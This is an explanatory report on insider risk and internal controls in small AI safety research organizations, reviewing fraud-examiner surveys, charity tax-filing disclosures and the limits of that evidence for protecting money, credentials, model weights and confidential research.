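# Internal controls and insider risk in small AI safety research organizations

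## What does insider risk mean in an organization of ten to fifty people?

An internal control is a rule, check or technical limit that prevents or reveals loss or error, such as requiring two approvals for a large payment or blocking a researcher's account from deleting backups. Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorized access causes harm, whether on purpose, through carelessness, or because an outsider has taken over their account. AI safety research organizations study how AI systems could do serious damage, and some test models for dangerous abilities. Small ones, with ten to fifty staff, may still hold millions in grant money, large cloud computing accounts, trained models, and information that AI developers have shared in confidence, and often only one or two people have access to each of these.

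### Who counts as an insider

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organizations on security risks from their own people, defines an insider as anyone who has, or previously had, authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources. Until May 2023, it used the term only for people who exploited their legitimate access or intended to. NPSA said it broadened the definition mainly because people with legitimate access also cause harm unintentionally, and because most definitions in the research literature were already based on access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the same criterion in *Defining Insider Threats*.

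The change matters in a small office, where fifteen colleagues who trust one another could reasonably have believed they had no insiders under the old definition. Being called an insider is not an accusation under the new definition, which covers all fifteen, as well as the outside bookkeeper, the contractor who can edit the code, the board members who receive confidential papers, and last summer's intern if nobody closed the account.

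Insiders can harm an organization deliberately, through carelessness, or by having their accounts compromised. Three hypothetical cases show how different these are. In a deliberate case, an operations manager registers a consultancy in a cousin's name and pays it $3,000 a month for "grant support." In a careless one, a researcher in a hurry posts a test script to a public website with the key to the organization's cloud account still in it. In a case of compromise, an engineer types a password into a convincing copy of the usual login page, and that night a stranger logs in as the engineer and downloads an unpublished model.

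CISA classifies the engineer's mistake as an accident, like a mistyped email address. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) treats stolen credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give whoever holds them access to a system) as a separate category. This is the better choice for designing controls, because the person doing the damage is an outsider acting deliberately. All three routes can be hard to tell apart while the harm is under way, because each may appear in the records as permitted activity on a valid account. A security executive at the software company SailPoint stresses this difficulty in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

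The Ponemon study covered 354 organizations, which lost an average of $19.5 million each to insiders in a year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, negligence and mistakes accounted for $10.3 million of that, malicious acts for $4.7 million, and employees tricked by outsiders for $4.5 million. These figures deserve caution because DTEX, a security vendor, sponsored the study, and an organization that can lose $19.5 million a year to insiders has little in common with a nonprofit of twenty employees. The proportions at a small organization could be quite different, but the figures are still a reason not to design every control around malicious insiders.

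### Preventing, detecting, and making do

The standard vocabulary for controls comes from accounting and public administration. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets it out in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book. GAO wrote the Green Book for federal agencies but allows nonprofits to adopt it as a framework.

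A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens, and a detective control discovers the event afterward so that someone can correct it. In the case of the cousin's consultancy, a preventive control would be a rule that a second person must approve every new payee. A detective control would be having a board treasurer read the list of payees each quarter and ask about unfamiliar names. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first. They generally cost less than trying to recover lost money, which may never come back. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly someone responds to what it finds.

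Least privilege is a preventive control that gives each person or program only the access its current work needs. It does not stop a hurried researcher from posting an access key, but it limits the damage. A key with administrator rights exposes everything, whereas one restricted to a folder of test results exposes only that folder. The principle also covers software, because automated scripts and AI agents act through credentials that someone has given them.

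The main preventive control for money is segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both take an asset and hide the loss. Every payment involves four duties. Suppose a cloud provider sends an invoice for $4,800.

1. Someone authorizes the payment, having checked that the organization ordered the computing time and received it.
2. Someone holds the asset, which today mostly means having the login that can move money out of the bank account.
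3. Someone records the payment in the accounts, with the date, the payee and the purpose.
4. Someone reconciles the record, comparing the organization's accounts with the bank's own statement and following up any difference.

If one person holds both the second and third duties, that person can send $4,800 to a private account and record it as cloud computing. The totals will still match the bank statement, so a reconciler who compares only totals will find nothing. Checking where the money went or asking for the invoice would expose the theft, but if the same person also does the reconciling, no one else will make those checks. This is one reason to expect only modest protection from reconciliation. It first exposed only about 5% of the frauds in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE).

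The four duties can be divided among fewer than four people, but they require more than one, and often more than a small organization can spare. GAO acknowledges that dividing duties is harder for smaller entities because few people hold authority. Where it is impractical, GAO asks for alternative controls, which accountants often call compensating controls: extra review of important processes, checks of randomly chosen transactions and their paperwork, periodic counts of assets, and reviews of the reconciliations themselves. A board member or an outside accountant can do most of these in a few hours a month. GAO also says small entities have an advantage because their managers work close to the daily business and talk directly with staff. A director who knows all eleven suppliers will notice a twelfth, but this offers no protection if the director added it.

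### Four assets that fail in different ways

The four duties were developed around cash and goods. An AI safety organization has other assets to lose, and their theft has different consequences.

| Asset | What the thief gets | What the owner may notice | What the owner can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The money itself | A gap between the accounts and the bank statement, unless a false entry covers it | Sometimes all of the loss, more often part or none |
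| Code and credentials | A copy | Strange logins, changed files or an unexpected computing bill | The owner can cancel a credential, but cannot recall copied code |
| Model weights | A copy | Perhaps a large transfer in the access logs | Nothing, since the copy runs without the owner's help |
| Sensitive research | A copy, or just the memory of having read it | Perhaps a record of who opened the document | Nothing, though the owner can warn those affected |

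Comparing an organization's books with its bank's records can reveal stolen money, because the organization does not control the bank's records. Money is also traceable in principle, and courts can order its return. In practice recovery is poor. In the ACFE data, 56% of victim organizations got nothing back and only 15% got everything, though a stolen secret can never be fully recovered.

Credentials fall between money and information. A thief can copy a key and leave the owner's copy in place, so nothing appears to be missing. The owner can cancel the key and issue another, which makes the stolen copy useless but doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it, such as running up a computing bill or copying the files it protected. A credential is therefore as valuable as what it opens, and in an organization that works in the cloud, it may open all the other assets in the table.

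Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Changing passwords after a theft does not stop someone from using a copy on their own hardware. A theft hardly matters if the developer has already published the weights, but it matters a good deal more if the organization trained the model to behave dangerously in order to study it, or holds unreleased weights under an agreement.

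Sensitive research information can be short enough to remember. METR is a nonprofit that works with AI developers to measure whether AI systems can act autonomously in ways that risk catastrophe. Its *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) lists the performance, identity and even existence of unreleased models among the sensitive information METR receives from collaborators. A person can reveal that a model exists without touching a computer, and the harm falls partly on the developer who shared the information, who may then share less.

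These differences change the balance between prevention and detection. A typical fraud in the ACFE data ran for twelve months before anyone found it, so a monthly check that works could save most of the money. But a person can copy a file in minutes, and the loss is then complete. Logs of who opened what can still help an organization decide whom to question, whom to warn, and which access to close before a second theft, and they deter people who know about them. Because logs cannot reduce the original loss, GAO's general preference for prevention applies much more strongly when the asset is information.

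### Ten people, thirty people, fifty people

An organization's size determines who is available to hold these duties. The arrangements described below for ten and fifty people are plausible sketches; the description for thirty people comes from METR.

With ten staff, eight probably do research. The director approves spending and decides whom to hire. One operations person pays the invoices, runs payroll, opens accounts for new colleagues, and either keeps the books or sends receipts to a bookkeeper. The researcher who set up the email and the code repository in the first month handles IT administration, and may still have full control of both three years later without anyone having decided it. Two or three people therefore hold nearly every power. If one of them is ill, work stops, so small organizations tend to share passwords, which makes it impossible to tell afterward who did what.

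METR's report describes the organization as of August 1, 2025, when it had approximately 30 staff. They are divided into eight functional areas, most of them in research, engineering and policy. One Operations Lead oversees finance, human resources, legal affairs and governance, and works with outside lawyers and accountants. Operations staff give administrative support. The chief executive has overall responsibility but mainly oversees research. An engineering lead runs the internal platform on which METR tests models. An IT and engineering team monitors the platform and manages the backups, while Operations and a System Administrator grant access. METR lists no separate finance department or security team.

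Much is already better at METR, with thirty people, than in an organization of ten. Outside accountants can provide an independent view of the books, and the person who oversees the money doesn't run the servers. It has enough engineers that nobody approves their own changes to the production software. But a single role still covers finance, hiring and contracts, which shows how few people a competent organization of thirty can put on these functions, even one that has had an outside security audit. This doesn't show that METR handles money poorly, because the audit covered the security of its testing platform and largely left out financial controls, and METR mentions expense approval policies that the person in this role may well have to follow.

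An organization of fifty people can probably afford a finance manager with a part-time bookkeeper, a full-time IT or security person, and someone who only recruits and looks after staff. Although these functions are now separate, each may still have only one person who understands it. The finance manager can have different people make and record payments, but the IT administrator can still read every mailbox and edit the logs that would show it. Dividing the administrator's access takes another technically able person, and such people are expensive and usually wanted for research, so growing organizations tend to divide control over money before control over IT systems.

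### How far the fraud evidence reaches

Most of the systematic evidence on insiders and controls in small organizations concerns fraud. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. This definition excludes careless researchers, engineers whose passwords are stolen, and people who leak documents out of conviction rather than for gain. Such leaks are plausible in AI safety, where people hold strong views about what the public should know.

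The ACFE data include some theft of information, but only within a category for noncash assets, which appears in 23% of cases. That category combines stolen inventory with misuse of confidential customer information, so it can't show how often the latter occurs, let alone how often model weights are stolen.

Any lesson for weights and research is therefore an inference, and some parts of it are sounder than others. The safest is about opportunity: little stops a person who can take something alone and also control the record of taking it, whether that person is a bookkeeper with the ledger or an administrator with the logs. The evidence on detection carries over less well, because fraud examiners can only report cases that somebody noticed, and copying leaves much less to notice. The dollar figures do not carry over at all, since the median loss in stolen cash does not help estimate the harm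 from leaking an unreleased model. An organization that ranked its risks by the fraud tables alone would guard its bank account well but might leave its most damaging secrets poorly protected.

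## What does the evidence show about fraud in small nonprofits?

Researchers know a fair amount about detected thefts from nonprofits but very little about how often thefts happen. The evidence comes mainly from cases that professional fraud examiners investigated and from losses that US charities disclosed on their tax returns. In the examiners' cases, a nonprofit typically lost tens of thousands of dollars, often through false invoices or expense claims. There is no reliable estimate of the chance that a nonprofit of twenty people will suffer such a theft in a given year.

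### What fraud examiners reported

For its 2026 study, ACFE ran an online survey from July to September 2025, open to holders of its Certified Fraud Examiner qualification. Each respondent described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, and these came from 143 countries. About 43% came from the United States and Canada.

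The loss figures for nonprofits come from 210 cases. The median loss was $69,000, and the middle half of the cases fell between $15,000 and $175,000. Nonprofits had the lowest median of any type of organization, compared with $120,000 for private companies and $140,000 for public ones. Their mean loss was much higher, at $474,000, because of a few very large thefts. The accounting firm Brady Ware's summary of the same study, *2026 Nonprofit Fraud Report* (2026), incorrectly gives the nonprofit median as $60,000. Fortune (2026) gives about $76,000, which comes from ACFE's 2024 edition.

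Organizations of all types with fewer than 100 employees did worse, with a median loss of $126,000 across 459 cases. The middle half of losses fell between $30,000 and $500,000. The median was the highest of the four size groups, though not by much, since the lowest was $100,000. A loss of $126,000 is negligible for a company with 10,000 employees, but it is over 8% of a $1.5 million budget.

A nonprofit with twenty staff belongs to both the nonprofit group and the small-organization group, and one group's median is nearly twice the other's. ACFE publishes no table that combines type with size, so it gives no figure for small nonprofits or for those with fewer than fifty staff. The small-organization group presumably includes many builders, shops and medical practices. The nonprofit group probably includes some very large institutions, as it did in an earlier ACFE survey analyzed in *An Investigation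 of Fraud in Nonprofit Organizations* (Greenlee, Fischer and colleagues, 2006). Just over half of the 58 nonprofits in that survey had fewer than 100 employees, but the mean was 4,606.

The nonprofit median is probably the better guide for a small AI safety organization. Among those 58 cases, Greenlee and colleagues found no significant relation between an organization's size and its loss. This suggests that small nonprofits lose about as much as large ones, though so few cases are thin evidence. Two ACFE medians also support using the nonprofit median: $76,000 across 82 cases in its 2026 category for religious, charitable and social service organizations, and $75,000 across 191 cases in *Fraud in Nonprofits* (2020).

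Greenlee and colleagues found a higher median loss, $100,000, in data from 2004, but this doesn't show that thefts have become smaller. ACFE then mailed its questionnaire to randomly chosen members and asked about their most recent cases, whereas it now asks about their largest.

### How the money leaves

The table shows how often each kind of scheme appeared in ACFE's 2026 cases, by size of organization. The losses and durations are medians for organizations of all sizes.

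| Scheme | Share of cases, under 100 employees | Share of cases, 100 or more | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 40% | 42% | $150,000 | 12 months |
| Billing | 28% | 18% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| Expense claims | 19% | 10% | $36,000 | 18 months |
| Theft of noncash assets | 19% | 21% | $75,000 | 12 months |
| Check and payment tampering | 18% | 8% | $114,000 | 13 months |
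| Skimming | 17% | 6% | $45,000 | 12 months |
| Payroll | 13% | 8% | $63,000 | 13 months |

These percentages are shares of reported frauds. All the small organizations in the study had suffered some fraud, so the 28% in the first column is the share of those victims that suffered billing fraud, not the share of small organizations in general.

In a billing scheme, the thief gets the organization to pay an invoice it should not pay. ACFE distinguishes three versions. The thief may set up a shell company that bills for goods or services it never provides, like the cousin's consultancy in the earlier example. The thief may exploit an unwitting genuine supplier, for instance by paying a bill twice and pocketing the refund. The thief may also buy personal things on the organization's account. Services are easier to fake than goods because there is no delivery for a colleague to count, and a research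 organization buys many services, such as consulting, data labeling, contract engineering and computing time.

In payment tampering, the thief interferes with the payment rather than the invoice. With paper checks, the thief can forge a signature, change the name of the payee, or intercept a check meant for someone else and forge the endorsement. Someone authorized to sign checks can also write one to themselves. With electronic payments, the thief can replace a real supplier's bank details with their own, so that a properly approved payment goes to the wrong account. The supplier will eventually complain, but colleagues may not see the complaint if the thief also handles the supplier's emails.

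Expense fraud causes the smallest losses of these schemes and lasts the longest. An employee can pass off a private trip as work, inflate a real cost, invent one, or claim the same cost more than once. For example, a researcher might fly to a conference, add two nights of holiday to the hotel bill, and submit the airfare in March and again in April. These schemes cost only $36,000 but ran for a median of 18 months, perhaps because each claim looks plausible on its own.

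Other differences between small and large organizations may matter less to a research nonprofit. Skimming means taking money before anyone records it, which is easiest where cash or checks arrive from many people. An organization funded by six large grants, all paid by bank transfer, has few opportunities for skimming. Payroll fraud often involves a "ghost employee," a made-up person on the payroll. In an office of fifteen, almost anyone who saw the payroll list would notice the extra name, but in many small offices only one person sees it.

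Corruption, the misuse of influence over a transaction, such as taking a kickback from a supplier, is about equally common in small and large organizations. Nearly every other scheme is more common in small ones, partly because frauds there tend to combine several types. ACFE counts a case under each scheme type it involves, so adding up the shares for all eleven types gives the average number of types per case, which is about 1.9 in organizations with fewer than 100 employees and 1.3 in larger ones. A likely explanation is that one person in a small office handles the invoices, the bank login and the expense claims, and somebody who steals through one of them can easily use the others. If so, discovering a false expense claim in a small organization is a good reason to check the supplier payments too.

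Billing fraud appeared in 30% of the 2020 nonprofit cases, expense fraud in 23% and payment tampering in 14%. The shares were almost the same in the 82 cases from religious, charitable and social service organizations in 2026, at 27%, 24% and 15%. Billing and expense fraud therefore seem to be typical of nonprofits as well as small organizations, but payment tampering appears in a smaller share of nonprofit cases than of small-organization cases.

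### Time, rank and tenure

The frauds in the 2026 study typically lasted twelve months before discovery, but their duration varied widely. The median loss was $40,000 for the third discovered within six months, $100,000 for those that lasted between seven and twelve months, and $1,115,000 for the 5% that lasted more than five years. Duration explains only part of this increase, because the people who can keep a fraud going for years also tend to control more money.

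ACFE's breakdown by rank shows how closely the two go together.

| Position of the thief | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Losses are smaller in nonprofits but rise just as steeply with seniority. In ACFE's 2020 nonprofit cases, the median loss was $21,000 for employees, $95,000 for managers and $250,000 for executives. *Fraud and Corruption in U.S. Nonprofit Entities* (Archambeault, Webber and Greenlee, 2015) also found that the size of the loss was related to the thief's role. It used press reports of 115 frauds rather than examiners' cases, so the relation is unlikely to be a product of ACFE's survey method. This is a problem for small organizations, where the people who can cause the largest losses are usually the ones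 who would investigate a suspicion.

Losses also rise with the thief's time in the organization. The median loss was $50,000 for people in their first year, $100,000 for those with one to five years, $138,000 for those with six to ten and $200,000 for those with more than ten. Greenlee and colleagues found the same pattern in nonprofits, where thieves with more than ten years' service took a median of $223,000. Rank probably explains some of this, because people who stay get promoted. In an organization founded four years ago, the founding operations manager may already have the access and trust that usually take ten years to build.

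The data don't show that long-serving staff are more likely to steal. The largest group of thieves, 45%, had been in their jobs for one to five years, and even that figure can't be used to judge risk without knowing how many honest employees had been there equally long. Only 15 of the cases, about 1%, involved someone in research and development, but this doesn't show that research organizations are safer. Researchers may be scarce in the workplaces that examiners visit, and in most of those workplaces they can't make payments. In an organization of ten, a researcher may well hold the company card and the administrator password.

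### What charities disclose on their tax returns

US tax filings provide evidence that does not depend on fraud examiners. Since 2008, larger tax-exempt organizations have had to state on their public annual return, Form 990, whether they became aware during the year of a "significant diversion" of their assets. A diversion is any unauthorized use of assets, including theft and embezzlement (Associations Now, 2014). The term is broader than occupational fraud because it covers diversions by anyone, including officers, volunteers, contractors, investment advisers and recipients of the organization's grants.

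A diversion is significant if the total discovered in the year exceeds the smallest of three amounts:

- 5% of the organization's gross receipts for the year
- 5% of its total assets at the end of the year
- $250,000

The organization must count the loss before subtracting any insurance payment or repayment by the thief. A charity with receipts of $3 million and assets of $2 million must disclose losses above $100,000, because 5% of its assets ($100,000) is less than 5% of its receipts ($150,000). A charity with receipts of $400,000 and assets of $150,000 must disclose losses above $7,500.

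The disclosure threshold reaches its maximum of $250,000 when a charity's receipts and assets are both at least $5 million. Some AI safety organizations are that large. At least three-quarters of the nonprofit thefts in ACFE's 2026 study were of $175,000 or less, so one of these organizations could suffer a theft that is fairly serious by nonprofit standards without having to disclose it.

Very small organizations are missing because they are exempt from this reporting duty. According to the law firm Venable (2014), the exemption covers organizations with less than $200,000 in gross receipts and less than $500,000 in assets. Most nonprofits never file the full form, according to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *A big story awaits you in the IRS Form 990* (2020). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires those that do to answer every item in the governance part of the form,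 including this question.

*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) is the largest of the academic studies. The researchers started with 1,177 disclosures that The Washington Post had collected from filings between 2008 and 2012. They removed filings that lacked data and those from unions, credit unions and other organizations that are not charities. They then read the explanations that charities must attach and found that 53 charities had made the disclosure by mistake, mostly because they had sold or transferred property to another charity. That left 764 disclosures by 682 charities.

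About 52% of the disclosures came from charities with annual budgets under $1 million, and 81% from those under $5 million. Human services charities made up the largest share, at 36%, followed by health and education. The breakdown does not list research organizations separately.

The explanations are often incomplete. Charities must describe what happened and how much they lost, yet only 319 of the 764 disclosures gave an amount or a range. The average among those was $1.5 million, about three times the mean for nonprofits in ACFE's study. The threshold raises this average by excluding smaller thefts, and a few huge losses can easily distort any average. Half of the disclosures identified someone inside the charity as responsible, 12% identified an outsider, and 38% identified no one.

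Harris and colleagues studied whether better-governed charities suffer fewer diversions, a question the next section covers. They paired each charity that had disclosed a diversion with one of similar size, in the same field and year, that had not. This is a sensible way to compare victims with other charities, but it cannot show how common theft is, because half of the sample were victims by design.

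### Thefts that never reach the data

Harris and colleagues note that a theft appears in the filings only if somebody detected it and the charity then reported it properly. Archambeault and colleagues tested the reporting step by checking whether charities whose frauds had appeared in the press between 2008 and 2011 had also disclosed them on Form 990. According to Harris and colleagues, 10% of the sample had not. These frauds were already public, so the charities had little left to hide, and the share that goes unreported could easily be higher where a theft stayed private.

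Some of this nondisclosure is probably innocent. In experiments described in *An Investigation of Nonprofit Reporting of Significant Diversions* (2021), participants were more likely to disclose a theft if they read the form's instructions, which define a significant diversion, or if they saw a more clearly worded question. Other charities have reasons to conceal or understate a loss. Bond Case Briefs' *Lawmakers React to Incomplete Disclosure of Charitable Asset Diversions* (2013) describes how members of Congress took an interest after reports that some charities had understated their losses.

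Nonprofit Quarterly took the small number of diversions on The Washington Post's list, with eleven organizations in Connecticut and three in Alabama, as a sign of the sector's honesty. That may be partly right, but the list would also be short if many charities fall below the size cutoff, many thefts fall below the threshold, and some charities answer wrongly. The filings offer no way to tell these explanations apart.

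A theft enters ACFE's data only if someone detects it and a certified examiner investigates it, identifies the thief, and chooses to answer the survey. In the 2026 study, 59% of the examiners worked in-house for a single organization. A nonprofit with twenty staff doesn't employ a fraud examiner, so a theft there is normally included only if the organization pays for an outside examiner or the police take the case. Neither is likely for a $4,000 theft. The cases from small organizations are therefore likely to be the more serious ones, which could be why their median loss is higher than that of larger organizations.

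The small organizations in the study also seem to have more auditing than is typical for their size. Of those with fewer than 100 employees, 38% had an internal audit department, which would be unusual in an organization of twenty people. Greenlee and colleagues found that more than 86% of the nonprofit victims in the 2004 data had external audits, a far higher rate than among nonprofits generally. This doesn't show that audits attract fraud, because organizations that can afford auditors are also more likely to be able to afford a fraud examiner, and so to appear in these data.

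ACFE asks each examiner to report only their largest case, which raises the loss figures further. In 2026, 29% of the examiners had investigated more than twenty frauds in the previous two years. The typical theft that an examiner sees is therefore smaller than the typical theft in ACFE's tables.

Press reports have the opposite weakness to in-house examiners' files, because they cover only cases that become public. In ACFE's study, 46% of victims never referred the case to law enforcement, and 35% of these cited fear of bad publicity. *Fraud in Canadian Nonprofit Organizations*, which used newspaper reports from 1998 to 2008, found a median loss of only $27,244. Canadian nonprofits may lose less, or the newspapers may have covered smaller cases than the examiners did.

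Nobody knows whether counting undetected thefts would raise or lower these figures. Many are probably small, such as padded taxi claims that no one checks. Others may be very large, because an unsupervised executive director can steal for a long time. Examiners find some executive frauds only after two years, which suggests that others remain undetected.

### Why no annual rate of theft follows

An annual theft rate is the number of organizations that suffered a theft in a year divided by the total number of organizations in the same population. ACFE's data cover only victims, so they don't include that total, and adding more cases would not supply it.

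Tax filings come closer. Harris and colleagues' sample contains 189 disclosures for 2010, and *IRS Publishes Highlights of Its Study of Charities 1985–2010* reports that over 269,000 charities filed returns for that tax year. That is about one disclosure for every 1,400 charities, or 0.07%. This is a rough rate of disclosure, and every gap described above makes it lower than the rate of theft, by an unknown amount. Greenlee and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which three-quarters of companies said they had experienced fraud in the previous twelve months. The two results differ by a factor of about a thousand, so fraud can look rare or widespread depending on which one is cited. However, KPMG surveyed companies rather than charities and counted fraud by customers as well as staff.

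The most commonly quoted figure is that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. ACFE asks fraud examiners in its survey what share of revenue they think organizations lose, and 5% is their collective opinion rather than a calculation from the cases in the survey. The examiners know a great deal about fraud, but they work in organizations where someone already suspects it, so they are poorly placed to judge how much occurs elsewhere. ACFE itself acknowledges that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable.

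People who repeat the examiners' opinion tend to state it with more certainty. In 2004 the examiners' estimate was 6%. Greenlee and colleagues applied it to the nonprofit sector's $665 billion in revenue and got a loss of about $40 billion a year, noting that this depended on the estimate being right. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Problem with Trust* then told a general audience that fraud costs the sector roughly $40 billion a year. Brady Ware likewise applies the current 5% estimate to nonprofits' operating budgets, although the examiners were estimating losses for organizations in general. The median theft in the Canadian study also happened to be about 5% of revenue, which adds to the confusion. That figure compares a single theft with the victim's income and excludes charities that lost nothing.

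The size of the implied losses is another reason to doubt the 5% figure. At that rate, a nonprofit with $3 million in revenue would lose $150,000 a year, more than the combined loss from two median nonprofit frauds. Some organizations surely do lose that much in a bad year. But if the average across all nonprofits were that high, either most of them would be suffering large thefts constantly without noticing, or a small number would be losing catastrophic sums. Even if a small number of catastrophic losses explained the average, it would be no guide to what an ordinary organization should expect.

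As of May 2026, according to Fortune, there was no clear data on how common nonprofit fraud is, or whether it is more or less common than fraud in companies and government agencies. Researchers could get better evidence by closely examining the books of a random sample of small nonprofits and counting the thefts, including those nobody had noticed. This would be expensive, and few charities would volunteer for it. An anonymous survey of a random sample would cost less, but it would still miss any thefts the respondents hadn't detected.

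Neither the disclosure rate nor the 5% figure is reliable enough to settle how much a board should spend on prevention. Taken literally, the disclosure rate implies that a charity with $3 million in revenue will suffer a reportable theft about once in 1,400 years, which would make almost no control worth paying for. At 5% of revenue, the same charity would lose $150,000 every year and should hire a full-time financial controller at once. A board can more usefully ask how much one person could take before anybody noticed, whether the organization would survive losing it, and how much it would cost to reduce that amount.

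## Do internal controls reduce fraud?

Internal controls probably reduce fraud, but the figures most often quoted in their favor can't prove it. Those figures come from ACFE's survey of fraud examiners, in which victims that had a given control lost less than victims that lacked it. Because the survey covers only victims, the comparison leaves out any organization where a control prevented a fraud. Tax filings and a handful of experiments provide better evidence, which is strongest for checks of individual transactions by someone other than the spender.

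### Losses with and without each control

ACFE asked each examiner which of 18 controls the victim had when the fraud occurred. The table gives the median fraud loss and duration for victims with and without each control. The last column gives the share of victims with fewer than 100 employees that had the control.

| Control | Median loss, with / without | Median duration in months, with / without | Small victims that had it |
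|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 | 41% |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 | 17% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 | 57% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 | 16% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 | 8% |
| Formal fraud risk assessments | $80,000 / $150,000 | 10 / 15 | 16% |
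| Fraud training for managers | $84,000 / $150,000 | 11 / 16 | 25% |
| Fraud training for employees | $85,000 / $141,000 | 12 / 15 | 25% |
| Employee support programs | $80,000 / $125,000 | 12 / 12 | 23% |
| External audit of financial statements | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 15 | 51% |
| Internal audit department | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 18 | 38% |
| Hotline | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 | 24% |
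| External audit of financial controls | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 16 | 30% |
| Management certification of accounts | $100,000 / $148,000 | 12 / 18 | 42% |
| Anti-fraud policy | $90,000 / $126,000 | 12 / 15 | 28% |
| Independent audit committee | $100,000 / $125,000 | 12 / 15 | 26% |
| Dedicated fraud team | $100,000 / $125,000 | 11 / 15 | 16% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 / $108,000 | 8 / 12 | 5% |

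Management review means managers regularly check accounts and transactions. Proactive data monitoring means searching the records for oddities, such as two suppliers with the same bank account, before anyone suspects fraud. Job rotation and mandatory vacations temporarily put someone else in an employee's job, which can expose a fraud that the employee must constantly work to hide.

Small organizations mostly lack the controls with the largest differences. Among victims with 100 or more employees, 79% had management review, 52% had surprise audits and 32% had rotation or mandatory vacations. Small victims were more likely to have a code of conduct or an annual external audit than these controls, but neither involves checking recent payments. The rates among small nonprofits may be even lower, because the small organizations in ACFE's data seem to be unusually well audited for their size.

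Examiners also named the main weakness that allowed each fraud. It was a lack of controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and missing management review in 18%. Poor tone at the top and a lack of competent people in oversight roles accounted for 7% each. Examiners made these judgments after the fact, and someone who knows how a theft worked can nearly always point to a check that would have stopped it. Many organizations with the same gap may never have had a theft.

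### Why a comparison of victims can mislead

ACFE generally writes that controls are "associated with" lower losses, though in one place it says that having a control "reduced" them by more than a third on average. The weaker wording is right, because organizations with these controls differ from those without them in many other ways.

Some of the differences in the table probably reflect how well an organization is run rather than the control itself. Victims with a code of conduct lost half as much as victims without one, but a document that employees sign on their first day is unlikely to halve a theft. Employee support programs, such as counseling, were associated with 36% lower losses but no difference in how long the fraud lasted. It seems most likely that employers who offer counseling are also better run in other respects, though the programs might relieve the money troubles that lead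 some people to steal.

Organizations that have one of these controls also tend to have others, but ACFE compares the controls one at a time. If the five largest differences in the table were separate effects, an organization with all five controls would lose about 97% less than one with none. Nothing in the data suggests a reduction that large, so the differences must partly measure the same thing.

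The groups differ in size, among other things. ACFE's figures imply that organizations with fewer than 100 employees made up about 44% of the victims without management review, but only about 13% of those with it. These small organizations had a median loss only slightly higher than that of larger ones, so headcount alone can't explain the gap between the groups. Other factors that vary with size might explain it, such as how often the thief runs the organization.

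An older analysis of ACFE data, Holtfreter (2008), tried to adjust for such differences. According to Harris and colleagues, it examined 128 nonprofit frauds and accounted for the thief's characteristics and the nonprofit's size. Only an anonymous hotline, and not audits or background checks, was consistently linked to smaller losses. With so few cases, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, but it shows that the results of simple comparisons may not hold after adjustment.

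Even if the two groups were otherwise identical, the comparison would still be flawed because ACFE sees only detected frauds, and some controls change which frauds people detect. Suppose that each of three groups of 100 organizations has nine would-be thieves, who would take $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $60,000, $90,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $400,000.

| Controls in the group | Thefts that come to light | Median known loss | Total stolen |
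|---|---|---|---|
| None | The five of $60,000 or more | $150,000 | $965,000 |
| A year-end check of every payment | All nine | $60,000 | $965,000 |
| The same check, plus a second approval that deters the four smallest thefts | The five of $60,000 or more | $150,000 | $900,000 |

With no controls, victims eventually notice only the larger thefts. The year-end check finds all nine thefts, but too late to stop any of them. It saves no money, yet it lowers the median known loss by 60%, more than any control in ACFE's table, because the known losses now include the smaller thefts. Adding the second approval prevents four thefts and saves $65,000, but the median rises back to $150,000. A survey of these victims would therefore make the year-end check look highly effective and the second approval look worthless or harmful.

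Real controls are probably better than the year-end check in this example, because early detection can end a theft that would otherwise have continued. The shorter durations in ACFE's data fit this explanation. So does its comparison of nonprofits, where frauds lasted a median of 8 months if employees had fraud training and 18 months if they did not. But a control that finds more small, short thefts would also lower the median duration, so these figures can't show whether controls end thefts sooner.

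### Charities with and without a reported theft

Tax filings allow a fairer test because the matched sample that Harris and colleagues drew from them includes charities that reported no theft. They used a regression to estimate how each of eleven governance measures related to the chance of a diversion, holding the others constant. The regression also adjusted for each charity's age, growth, size, share of spending on its mission, and number of revenue sources.

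| Governance measure | Charities with a diversion | Matched charities | Clear link after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | 52% | 67% | Yes |
| Management kept in-house | 86% | 92% | Yes |
| Board receives Form 990 before filing | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Written conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | Yes |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | No |
| Written whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | No |

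Harris and colleagues report that an audit and in-house management were each associated with about a 35% lower likelihood of a diversion. The figure is approximate and appears to be the regression coefficient for audits, −0.350, read as a percentage. The paper sets out a logistic regression, in which that coefficient means the odds are about 30% lower, since e^−0.350 is 0.70. The paper also calls its model a probit in one place, and in a probit the same coefficient would mean a drop of roughly 40%.

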